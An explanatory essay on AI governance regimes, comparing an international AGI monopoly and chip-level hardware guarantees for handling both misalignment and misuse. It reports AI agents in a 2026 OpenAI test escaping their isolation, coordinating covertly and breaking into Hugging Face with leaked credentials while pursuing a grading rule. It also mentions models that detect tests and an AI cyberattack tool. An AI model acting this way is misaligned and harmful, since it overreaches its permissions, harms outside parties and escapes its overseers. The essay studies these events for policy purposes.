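# AI governance regimes claimed to cover both misalignment and misuse

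## What accidents and misuse each require of a regime

AI governance is the effort to control, through laws, treaties and technical measures, who may build, hold and use advanced AI. A regime is a set of such rules and the bodies and devices that enforce them. Arguments about what a regime should prevent most often concern two dangers: misalignment, in which a well-meaning developer builds a system that acts against human intentions, and misuse, in which a malicious person uses a properly working system to do harm.

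Supporters of three different proposals say that a single regime could deal with both misalignment and misuse. The first would give an international project the sole right to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do). The second would build enforcement into every advanced AI chip. The third would require developers to test their models before release and protect them from theft. These claims need careful assessment because a measure that prevents an accident may do nothing to stop an attacker.

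### What there is to govern

Most modern AI models are computer programs that learn from data rather than follow rules written by people. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that developers cannot recall released weights, that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily, and that they can run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

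The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step by a computer. A regime can set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which its rules apply. This is appealing because few organisations can afford the biggest runs. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. However, training computation is only a rough proxy for a system's ability. Bengio and colleagues also report that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training and from extra computation at the time of use, and a training total doesn't count the latter.

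A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today and still be as dangerous as it was then.

### Two break-ins

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the worst case, people can no longer correct or stop the system, which researchers call loss of control.

In July 2026 a case of misalignment at OpenAI affected another company. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server for software packages and make the same server send requests to the internet.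 They looked for answers to the test. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed on the open internet. Within two days the agents had combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to gain administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. Most of them already had the answer the test asked for, but they continued because they had read the published grading rules and concluded that they also had to show they had found it by the proper route. OpenAI's own grader did not check the route. Some agents declined to take part. One hesitated to attack an outside company but went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents'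 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated among themselves.

Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to do serious harm. For example, in August 2026 a Chinese cybersecurity engineer put a free program called ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the program can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. The FBI found that some intrusions went from the choice of a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that the program lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once. The engineer denied responsibility for the crimes and eventually took the program down, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition still circulate.

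By early December the problem was no longer limited to the one program. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes AI-driven campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The damage is hard to assess. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, points out that the notice names no victims, and Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking ARTEX to the series of technology outages that affected Americans in November.

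### What would have prevented each

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system. A developer facing misalignment does not want the harm, so it has reason to act on a warning.

Much of OpenAI's account of the events of July describes warnings that did not reach the right people. In late May, one of its teams saw agents posting on a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. OpenAI used monitoring software on much of its other work but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Afterwards, the company paused some training of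 models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August, at what it calls significant cost.

A developer in that position needs knowledge, time and relief from competition, because a developer that pauses loses ground to rivals that keep going. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) shows how competition can lead a company to disable a working safety system. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. More engineers, or better ones, might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

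Only a few projects work at the frontier, so this kind of help seems manageable. But a developer does not bear all the harm its accidents cause. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain by deploying it but still too risky for society to gain. Better information will not remove the developer's incentive to deploy such a system, so even a regime concerned only with accidents would need some power to block deployment.

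None of this would have slowed down an ARTEX user. A warning that a model is good at breaking into networks makes it more attractive to someone who wants to break into them. To prevent misuse, a regime has to restrict access or deter people with the threat of punishment, and it has to cover everyone who can get the capability for as long as it stays dangerous. A single gap may be enough for misuse to continue. The attacks went on after the engineer withdrew the original ARTEX.

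### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes the difference in terms of what a policy targets. A policy can target the frontier, meaning whatever systems are the most advanced at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Frontier systems stay expensive, so a government can find them by looking for the largest clusters of chips. A fixed capability becomes cheaper to reach once somebody has reached it, so a government that wants to contain it must watch a growing number of people using less and less equipment.

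Toner compares the problem to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by tracking large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A measure that is sensible for one purpose can therefore fail at another. Export controls cannot stop someone from setting up eight AI chips in a basement, but they could limit how many organisations assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier training run may take.

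Toner concludes that governments should not try to contain dangerous capabilities indefinitely, and should use whatever delay they get to prepare defences. She says explicitly that this argument about misuse does not extend to AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to technologies that put power in bad hands but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Some advocates of strict control have blurred this distinction. In Toner's experience, they often cite the threat of terrorism in public while worrying at least as much about takeover, which sounds stranger to outsiders.

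Accidents are mostly a matter for frontier targets and misuse for fixed-capability ones, but models behind the frontier can cause accidents too. If a model at this year's frontier could escape its developer's control, many more developers will be able to build an equally capable model some years later, and some of them will be careless. A regime that covers only the frontier relies on the leading developers having found a remedy by then and on everyone else using it.

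### Whether the labels matter

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo favors dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly consist of telling it to carry out a task, and that after this first step the two dangers look much the same. Much of the defensive work also overlaps. Finding a model that will act against its developers under some rare condition is similar to finding one in which an intruder has planted a hidden trigger.

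Ngo argues that the problem depends on who is acting. If the worry is terrorists, releasing open-weight models that could help with biological weapons looks like a mistake. But he thinks that military programmes have probably produced most of the worst biological weapons, and that a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes weights. Open models might help against a state, because defenders can use them. Likewise, a misaligned model on a lone server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces. Ngo suggests thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. He says that for most purposes it is unnecessary to know whether the people or the AIs are in charge.

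The July break-in supports Ngo's point that the two can look alike. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. The two dangers can also combine. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the company. Still, the first step, which Ngo plays down, determines whether a regime has someone willing to work with it. OpenAI began stopping its tests when it found out what was going on, whereas the people using ARTEX knew all along.

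Developers who don't intend harm but take little trouble to avoid it fit neither label. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* understood its author to mean that such negligence might account for most of the risk of existential catastrophe, and placed it between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. His point about the word is fair, but a regime whose rules work only on developers who want to be careful would still fail to address negligent ones.

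Success against one danger can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current AI alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think better techniques need not. Guest and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them.

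### Six cases

Intentions and actors both matter, then, and a regime that claims to cover both dangers has to cope with at least these situations:

1. A careful developer's misaligned model does harm during internal deployment, meaning while the developer uses it for its own work, before or without release. The Hugging Face break-in belongs here, with the reservation that OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks.
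2. Such a model passes its tests and does harm after release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell test settings apart from real use, so a pass may mean less than it seems to.
3. A small group gets dangerous help from a released service or from downloaded weights. The company behind a service can watch for abuse and close accounts, while nobody can do that for a model on the group's own machines.
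4. A state steals frontier weights. It gets the model without having to train it, and may go on to misuse it or simply to run it with too little care.
5. A careless developer outside the regime trains its own model.
6. Those who run the regime misuse its models. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", the principal being whoever the system is aligned with. Alignment makes it worse, because the system does what the wrong person wants. Definitions of misuse as something that users do against the developer's wishes, such as the one Shah and colleagues adopt, leave this case out.

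### Four questions to ask of any regime

The cases differ in whom the regime must bind. For an accident inside a frontier laboratory, binding a few companies is enough. The small group in case 3 could be almost anyone with a computer, so the regime would have to bind far more people. In case 6, it has to bind its own staff and the governments behind them.

The stage at which a regime acts also matters. Rules can apply when somebody buys chips, trains a model, deploys it internally or releases it. A check at release comes too late to prevent harm during internal deployment, and it never happens if someone steals the weights or a developer outside the regime ignores the rules.

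The things a regime must detect also differ in how hard they are to find. A building full of AI chips is hard to hide, but a copied file of weights is much easier. A model that behaves well only during testing may pass the tests meant to catch it.

Finally, accidents and misuse differ in how long the regime must last. To prevent accidents at the frontier, it might need to last until researchers know how to build frontier systems safely and other developers have adopted the method. If it prevents misuse by keeping a capability out of reach, it has to last until defences make that capability tolerable, even as the number of people who could obtain it keeps growing.

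## A single international project with the sole right to build AGI

Only a few organisations can afford to develop frontier AI, so governments could replace them with a single project that governments jointly own or oversee, and forbid everyone else to build AGI. Supporters expect this to reduce accidents, because a developer without competitors can take its time, and to reduce misuse, because there would be fewer dangerous models to steal or abuse. How much it would reduce either depends on which countries join and what the ban still allows others to build.

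### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium of states that would run "the world's only advanced AI facility". Training an advanced model anywhere else would be illegal. The consortium would put safety ahead of speed, and its facility would be among the most secure on Earth, with computers isolated from the internet, background checks on scientists and possible prison sentences for leaks. Member states would jointly support it and share the results, probably starting with scientific advances such as new medicines.

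They defend giving one project the sole right to build AGI by arguing that inspecting a finished model may be too late. A system could become dangerous during training, so somebody must be able to stop the training. They add that governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to build them.

The ban would use two thresholds for training computation. At the lower one, which Hausenloy and colleagues call the Frontier Threshold, a developer would have to accept monitoring, reporting and regular audits by its own government. At the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, the law would prohibit training outside MAGIC. They suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which was strict even in 2023. Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that OpenAI used about twenty times as much, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, to train GPT-4, its leading model that year.

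Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would enforce the limit first. They already track the size of the jobs they run, so Hausenloy and colleagues think countries would need no new monitoring for this step. But a company or state that owns enough chips doesn't need a cloud provider. To keep the ban going, members would have to track advanced chips and stop exporting the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

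MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If that worked, they would move slowly to more capable models; otherwise, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) developed this into three tiers. Companies could do as they liked below a "danger threshold". Above it, they would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Beyond a second, higher limit, only MAGIC could develop AI. Companies in the middle tier could offer evidence that getting round a model's safeguards costs more than $100,000, so the tier would cover some misuse as well as accidents. But Miotti admits that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until they do, a regulator who took the requirement seriously would have to refuse every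 application, effectively extending the ban to the middle tier.

### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project with a much looser ban. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners set up a shared network of communications satellites. MacAskill tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, and he goes into detail so that others can find the mistakes. He calls the note work in progress and doesn't currently plan to pursue it further.

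The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares. Members would promise not to train models above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, without the project's approval. The project would also check that members were not giving their models the ability to automate a meaningful part of AI research. The concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up the development of better ones.

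Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would do the development under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get so far ahead that it could slow down at critical moments. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and would "gladly trade earlier-AGI for the developers having more control". MAGIC's researchers would instead show that existing capabilities were safe before scaling up.

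The Forethought plan would give countries outside the project a reason to respect the ban. A country would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission and had not attacked members. It could then buy access to the project's models, trade in products made with AI and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate that country's sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

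MacAskill also wrote a draft treaty that requires models to be "safe" and "secure". A model is safe if its developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of loss of control and it cannot help "rogue actors" carry out catastrophic plans, for example with new biological weapons. It is secure if even a state cannot steal it by cyberattack and nobody can realistically alter it to make it unsafe.

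This promise to cover both dangers is unusually explicit, but it describes what the project should achieve, not how. The second condition alone is very hard to meet. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a public challenge in which several people defeated a specially protected model in all ten test cases within five days.

### Plans that rely less on the project

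*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others, has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people, for 20 years. In the second, international institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Scientists lay the foundations for transformative AI that stays under human control only in the third. The plan therefore relies mainly on the ban, which would hold even if joint research failed.

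Belfield proposes building up to a joint project through three other institutions. Governments would regulate frontier developers at home, and might eventually require approval before large training runs and before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would check that the national rules were working. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

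The fourth institution is a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies, which Belfield compares with the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Rival projects would remain legal, but the partnership would have first claim on the newest chips, and perhaps eventually an exclusive one, so rivals would have to use the previous generation. Because the other three institutions would still regulate developers outside the partnership, this plan depends less on a monopoly to prevent misuse. Belfield says it may take decades.

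### How one project is supposed to reduce both dangers

The argument about accidents is that a project without rivals could divide its effort between capability and safety as it thought best, and could pause without losing anything to a competitor. In the Forethought note, MacAskill suggests that even being able to pause for a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of two competing developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible.

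Proponents argue that a single project would reduce misuse by controlling access to its models. It would have only one family of models to protect, and no competitor could win customers by publishing weights or relaxing safeguards. Belfield compares the project to a central plant that enriches uranium for power stations. The project would train the models and either serve them to users itself or send them to licensed companies. Inspectors would monitor those companies to make sure nobody copied the weights or retrained a model for dangerous purposes.

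MAGIC would need to protect its research as well as its model weights. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine its researchers finding a way to get the same ability while relying on smaller opaque models. If the method became public, people elsewhere could apply it to their largest models and make them much more powerful. A safety discovery could then help both careless developers and malicious users, so MAGIC would have to vet even its safety research before sharing it with member states.

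They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets. This is an odd example, because the Soviet Union had several spies in the project. Belfield thinks the physicist Klaus Fuchs was perhaps the most important of them.

### Models below the limit

Hausenloy and colleagues say little about misuse of models below the Frontier Threshold, which MAGIC would leave alone. They don't dismiss it, but they argue that these models "take supervised actions, not autonomous ones" and that human oversight and evaluation can largely control them. That description was reasonable for most chatbots in 2023 but fits the models people use now poorly.

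*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. OpenAI's agents were far more advanced than anything MAGIC would have let OpenAI train, so the break-in doesn't prove that a small model would behave the same way. But whether a model acts by itself also depends on the software around it. ARTEX, for example, works with any large language model, however little computation went into training it. A weaker model will be a worse attacker, but it can still operate unsupervised.

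The appeal to oversight has a more basic problem when the danger is misuse, because the model's supervisor is the one who wants to do harm. An ARTEX user who watches every step will only make the attack work better, whereas a well-meaning user may catch an accident.

A ban on training also does not affect existing models. According to Belfield, training Llama 3, whose weights Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, forty times MAGIC's limit. Anyone with a copy could keep running and modifying it after a treaty took effect.

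MacAskill's limit leaves more models uncovered. In 2024 Belfield expected models of the GPT-5 generation to take between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP to train, so under a limit of 10^27 companies could lawfully keep training models of about that size and giving them away. The Forethought draft's definition of "safe" applies to the project's own models, and the treaty sets no such test for models that others train below the limit. Both plans would allow the limit to be lowered over time, but enforcing a lower limit would involve the growing burden of policing that Toner describes.

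Supporters can fairly reply that one regime need not do everything, and Hausenloy and colleagues say that other institutions, such as an auditing body, could complement MAGIC. But the monopoly would then cover accidents and misuse at the frontier, and something else would have to deal with attackers who use ordinary models.

### Whether the project's own work would be safe

Some people who want a limit on training computation object to exempting anyone from it. They argue that the limit is needed because nobody, including MAGIC, knows how to build AGI safely. Countries will want to exceed a certainly safe limit for projects they consider vital, but if the limit is too high for anyone to be sure it is safe, MAGIC should not exceed it either. They also expect the exemption to be hard to defend in public, because people may accept that something is too dangerous for anyone to build but are less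 likely to accept that one privileged group should build it anyway.

The reply is that MAGIC could stop and wait, and would have to if it could not show that its models were safe. Stopping is much harder for a company in a race, so the same experiment may be less dangerous if MAGIC runs it.

This answers only part of the objection, because it assumes that researchers would recognise the danger in time. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves think that a system might improve rapidly during training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which studies a project run by the US government alone, that a sufficiently powerful model could escape before its training was complete. Keeping MAGIC's computers off the internet would make escape harder.

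One option in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would narrow the exemption. Only an international joint lab could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody, including the lab, could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. Deciding in advance which class a system belonged in would be difficult.

The project would also have to be willing to stop. MacAskill's contractors would be working towards superintelligence for governments and shareholders that had paid for enormous training runs and expected a return. The Forethought draft treaty calls for a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the tests and precautions a developer needs as its models become more capable. Miotti rejects such policies when companies adopt them voluntarily, partly because nobody enforces them and partly because they let a developer continue until a test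 reveals danger. A treaty could make the policy enforceable, but developers could still continue until a test revealed danger unless members also agreed that they had to prove safety first, as MAGIC's developers would.

Even a project with no rivals could fail to get warnings to the people in charge, a failure that was part of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report to a project's leaders at regular intervals, after every set increase in computation, and whenever a model shows an ability on a given list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a board of technical experts with legal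 power to refuse new training runs, and warns that without enough caution and security, a central project may damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

In July 2026, Finke made a similar point when considering whether the creation of a global project should be a reason to relax an international limit on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt and makes such a project one of the conditions for ending it. Finke argues that a joint project "only indirectly addresses risks from AI", because it does so by allowing its members to put enough resources into safety. The members would still have to decide when to restrict their own work and when to resume it, although under much better conditions than competing companies face.

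### What would bring in the United States and China

All of this depends on the project having no serious rivals. The United States builds the most capable models, and Finke puts China about seven months behind, so an agreement that left out either country would not end the race.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans. In a paper addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti imagined most of the major AI powers signing a treaty within a year, which did not happen. Miotti proposed giving countries that joined access to MAGIC's expertise, and imposing chip export controls and sanctions on countries that did not.

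MacAskill tries to make the project attractive to the United States by giving it just over half the votes, which would leave it largely in control. In the Forethought plan, allies would contribute talent, secure the supply of chips and share the cost. On current trends, a single training run could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Allies could also put pressure on the United States by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or to supply China instead. Belfield doubts that a similar threat, in which allies take their resources to a project of their own, would be credible, because East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence.

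MacAskill agrees that many of these demands seem unlikely today. They would become more plausible if governments believed an intelligence explosion was close, since a country left out might then expect to lose all its power. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet. The project would then have to appeal to them more as a way to save money.

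China is harder to bring in. MacAskill leaves it off the list of founders because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it, and leaves Taiwan off to make it easier for China to join later. As a member or a country in good standing, China would receive profits, access to models and a promise about its sovereignty. But the United States would have most of the votes in the organisation making that promise, and China would have to give up the frontier training that might protect it if the promise were not kept.

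Belfield calls a joint US–China project "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the technology's military value and the risk of espionage. He prefers an allied project that would reassure China without including it. A government would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret if it first had to persuade allies and companies, and the project could share redacted test results with China without giving away its advantage.

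Rendall and colleagues offer a better reason to expect some cooperation. A race exposes both the United States and China to being overtaken, to war and to losing control of AI, and loss of control could be catastrophic for both, whichever country built the system. They also think it is far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence. But a government that wants to avoid a race may still not want to submit to a monopoly. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the monitoring an agreement would need. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting chips to China, which weakens the main threat Miotti would use against countries that stay out.

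A joint project would require a level of coordination that Finke describes as perhaps unprecedented, and it might become powerful compared with any one of its members. Few governments would normally seek to create such a body. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that, historically, states have almost always begun governing a new technology with narrow measures rather than a comprehensive regime. For AI, this might mean agreeing on what counts as a critical incident and reporting one within about 72 hours.

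A project limited to democratic allies is easier to imagine, but it would leave China free to compete. MacAskill lists racing and conflict among the possible downsides of leaving China out. If China did compete, the allies could be careful only while they remained well ahead.

### The cases it leaves open

Of the six cases in the previous section, the project would help most with a careful developer's own accidents, before release (case 1) and after it (case 2). If it kept its weights and served its models itself, it could withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once. Miotti proposes that governments practise this, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. However, Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They suggest a small network of labs as a compromise, though this would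 be somewhat less secure.

The small group in case 3 would lose access to the most dangerous new models unless the project chose to release them. The group could still use older weights and any models that developers lawfully trained below the limit.

A single project could make theft by a state (case 4) more or less likely. One facility is easier to guard than several companies, but it would hold the most valuable models in the world, and every member country adds people whom a spy could recruit. Belfield ranks an allied project above a private one for security but below one run by a single country. The benefits of good standing would give some governments less reason to steal, but would not deter a government that the project had already cut off.

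A careless developer outside the regime (case 5) could work legally below the limit. Members could stop a developer in another country from exceeding it only by denying the developer chips or pressuring its government, and they might have little warning. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

The project would worsen case 6, misuse by those who run the regime. Forethought lists concentration of power among MacAskill's main hesitations. Today, a government or company that abused its AI would face others with models nearly as good. If the monopoly worked as intended, whoever gained control of the project would have the only AGI in the world.

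## Rules enforced inside every advanced AI chip

A ban on large training runs works only if someone can check compliance, and governments may not want foreign inspectors to see how their best models are made. One proposed way around this is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a device on an AI chip that would prove to outsiders how the owner was using the chip, or block uses that broke the rules. Several countries and companies could then keep developing AI, with no need for a monopoly, because each would have evidence that the others were following the same rules.

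The idea came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. In the original version, each chip would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described an early design, and by then a team was already building a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. ARIA then commissioned three longer reports, published in April 2025. They keep the device but largely drop fully automatic enforcement, at least for early versions. The reasons differ for misuse and for loss of control.

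### The device

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two main parts. One is the guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, encrypt the chip's output, and sign statements about what the chip has done. It signs with a secret key, so outsiders can tell that a statement came from a genuine device.

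A secure enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to break in, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secret keys and can destroy the chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The design would be public so that each country's experts could search it for hidden weaknesses.

Owners might have to install an approved update about every three months to keep their chips running. In the talk *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple suggested updates as often as every ten minutes, which would let governments respond to an AI emergency.

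Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four ways to add these functions:

- Software on the ordinary processors that manage AI chips would be the quickest. It could help a developer prove what it had run, but it couldn't stop the developer from running something else.
- Changes to firmware, the low-level code inside a chip's components, are harder to get round. They would probably need the manufacturer's help, because many components accept only code that the manufacturer has signed.
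- A retrofitted part could go into existing servers. The most promising candidate is the network interface controller, which links a server to the rest of the data centre and already handles the data that passes between servers.
- Custom hardware in the chip itself would offer the best security and the best view of the chip's work, but it would take the longest.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add custom hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A firmware or retrofitted version could be in use in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a major research effort at $10 million to $100 million. They guess that data centre owners would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances,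 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong support from leadership.

They wanted devices in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. This was ambitious by their own estimates. Even if manufacturers had started on custom hardware as soon as the report appeared, older chips would have remained useful at the frontier until at least the end of 2028, and perhaps until 2033.

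### Which chips, and whether to prove or to block

Two choices determine what a flexHEG regime can achieve. Governments could require the device only on some chips, such as those in the data centres that train the largest models, or on all new AI chips for data centres. They could also use it for verification, which proves what a chip has done, or for enforcement, which stops a chip from doing forbidden work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also distinguishes verification from enforcement, sorting 20 chip-control mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

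With verification alone, owners can use their chips however they like and can refuse to prove anything. Somebody has to penalize refusal, perhaps by cutting off future chip sales. This can work on a company or a government, which has a lot to lose. But Aarne and Petrie (2025) admit in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the people most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to respond to sanctions.

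Enforcement doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation, so a smuggled chip would still block forbidden work. But it adds little if only some chips have the device, because a developer willing to break the rules openly can switch to other chips. Governments would have to put the device on nearly all new data-centre chips to gain much from enforcement.

Misalignment and misuse therefore call for different versions of the device. Verification in a few large data centres could do much to reassure careful developers about one another. Stopping a malicious user requires enforcement on almost every chip the user could get, which is much harder. FlexHEG can address both dangers, but a government that adopted the easier version would get protection mainly against accidents.

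### A training run

If a treaty limited training runs to 10^26 FLOP, a developer might want to show that its new model was trained within the limit. Petrie and Aarne describe how the devices could count the operations across many chips.

1. Every chip is switched off and on again to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor then creates a new identification number and sets its counter to zero.
2. The processor counts the operations as the chip works. Whenever the chip sends results to another chip, the processor attaches a log that lists every chip that contributed to those results and how many operations each one performed.
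3. The processor at the other end adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The separate entries prevent double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. With only a running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A full log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange anyway.

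A developer might try to evade the limit by stopping just below it and feeding the half-trained model into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, auditors could inspect the data, or the devices could accept large amounts of unexplained data only after a delay. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP this way.

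The guarantee processor also has to verify that the chip performed the operations it reported. It could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Even a processor about 1/192 as powerful as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be useful for this.

At the end, the devices combine their records into a signed statement that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The statement needn't reveal the exact total, the data or the model's design. A developer could also prove that it hadn't carried out a secret run elsewhere in the same data centre by accounting for everything all the chips there had done.

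Dalrymple suggests that the devices could also keep the weights encrypted during a large run and let the developer extract them only after the model has passed a set of tests. One test might use a second AI system to attack the model and look for weaknesses.

### A use of the finished model

Suppose a hospital in another country wants to run the model on its own servers. The developer's devices encrypt the weights so that only certain chips at the hospital can decrypt them. When a doctor asks a question, the guarantee processor there makes sure the required safeguards are running alongside the model. The developer doesn't see the question, and the hospital can't copy the weights or retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

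Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. It would give users much of the privacy and independence of an open-weight model, while the developer would keep the kind of control over safeguards it has when it runs the model itself. If it worked, it would be a significant improvement on both open-weight release and developer hosting.

### The claim to cover both dangers

Aarne and Petrie think the device may be most valuable as a single system that can address several problems and adapt to new ones. When they describe a comprehensive agreement, they assume it would focus on safety norms and malicious use, because they consider flexHEGs "particularly well suited for these purposes".

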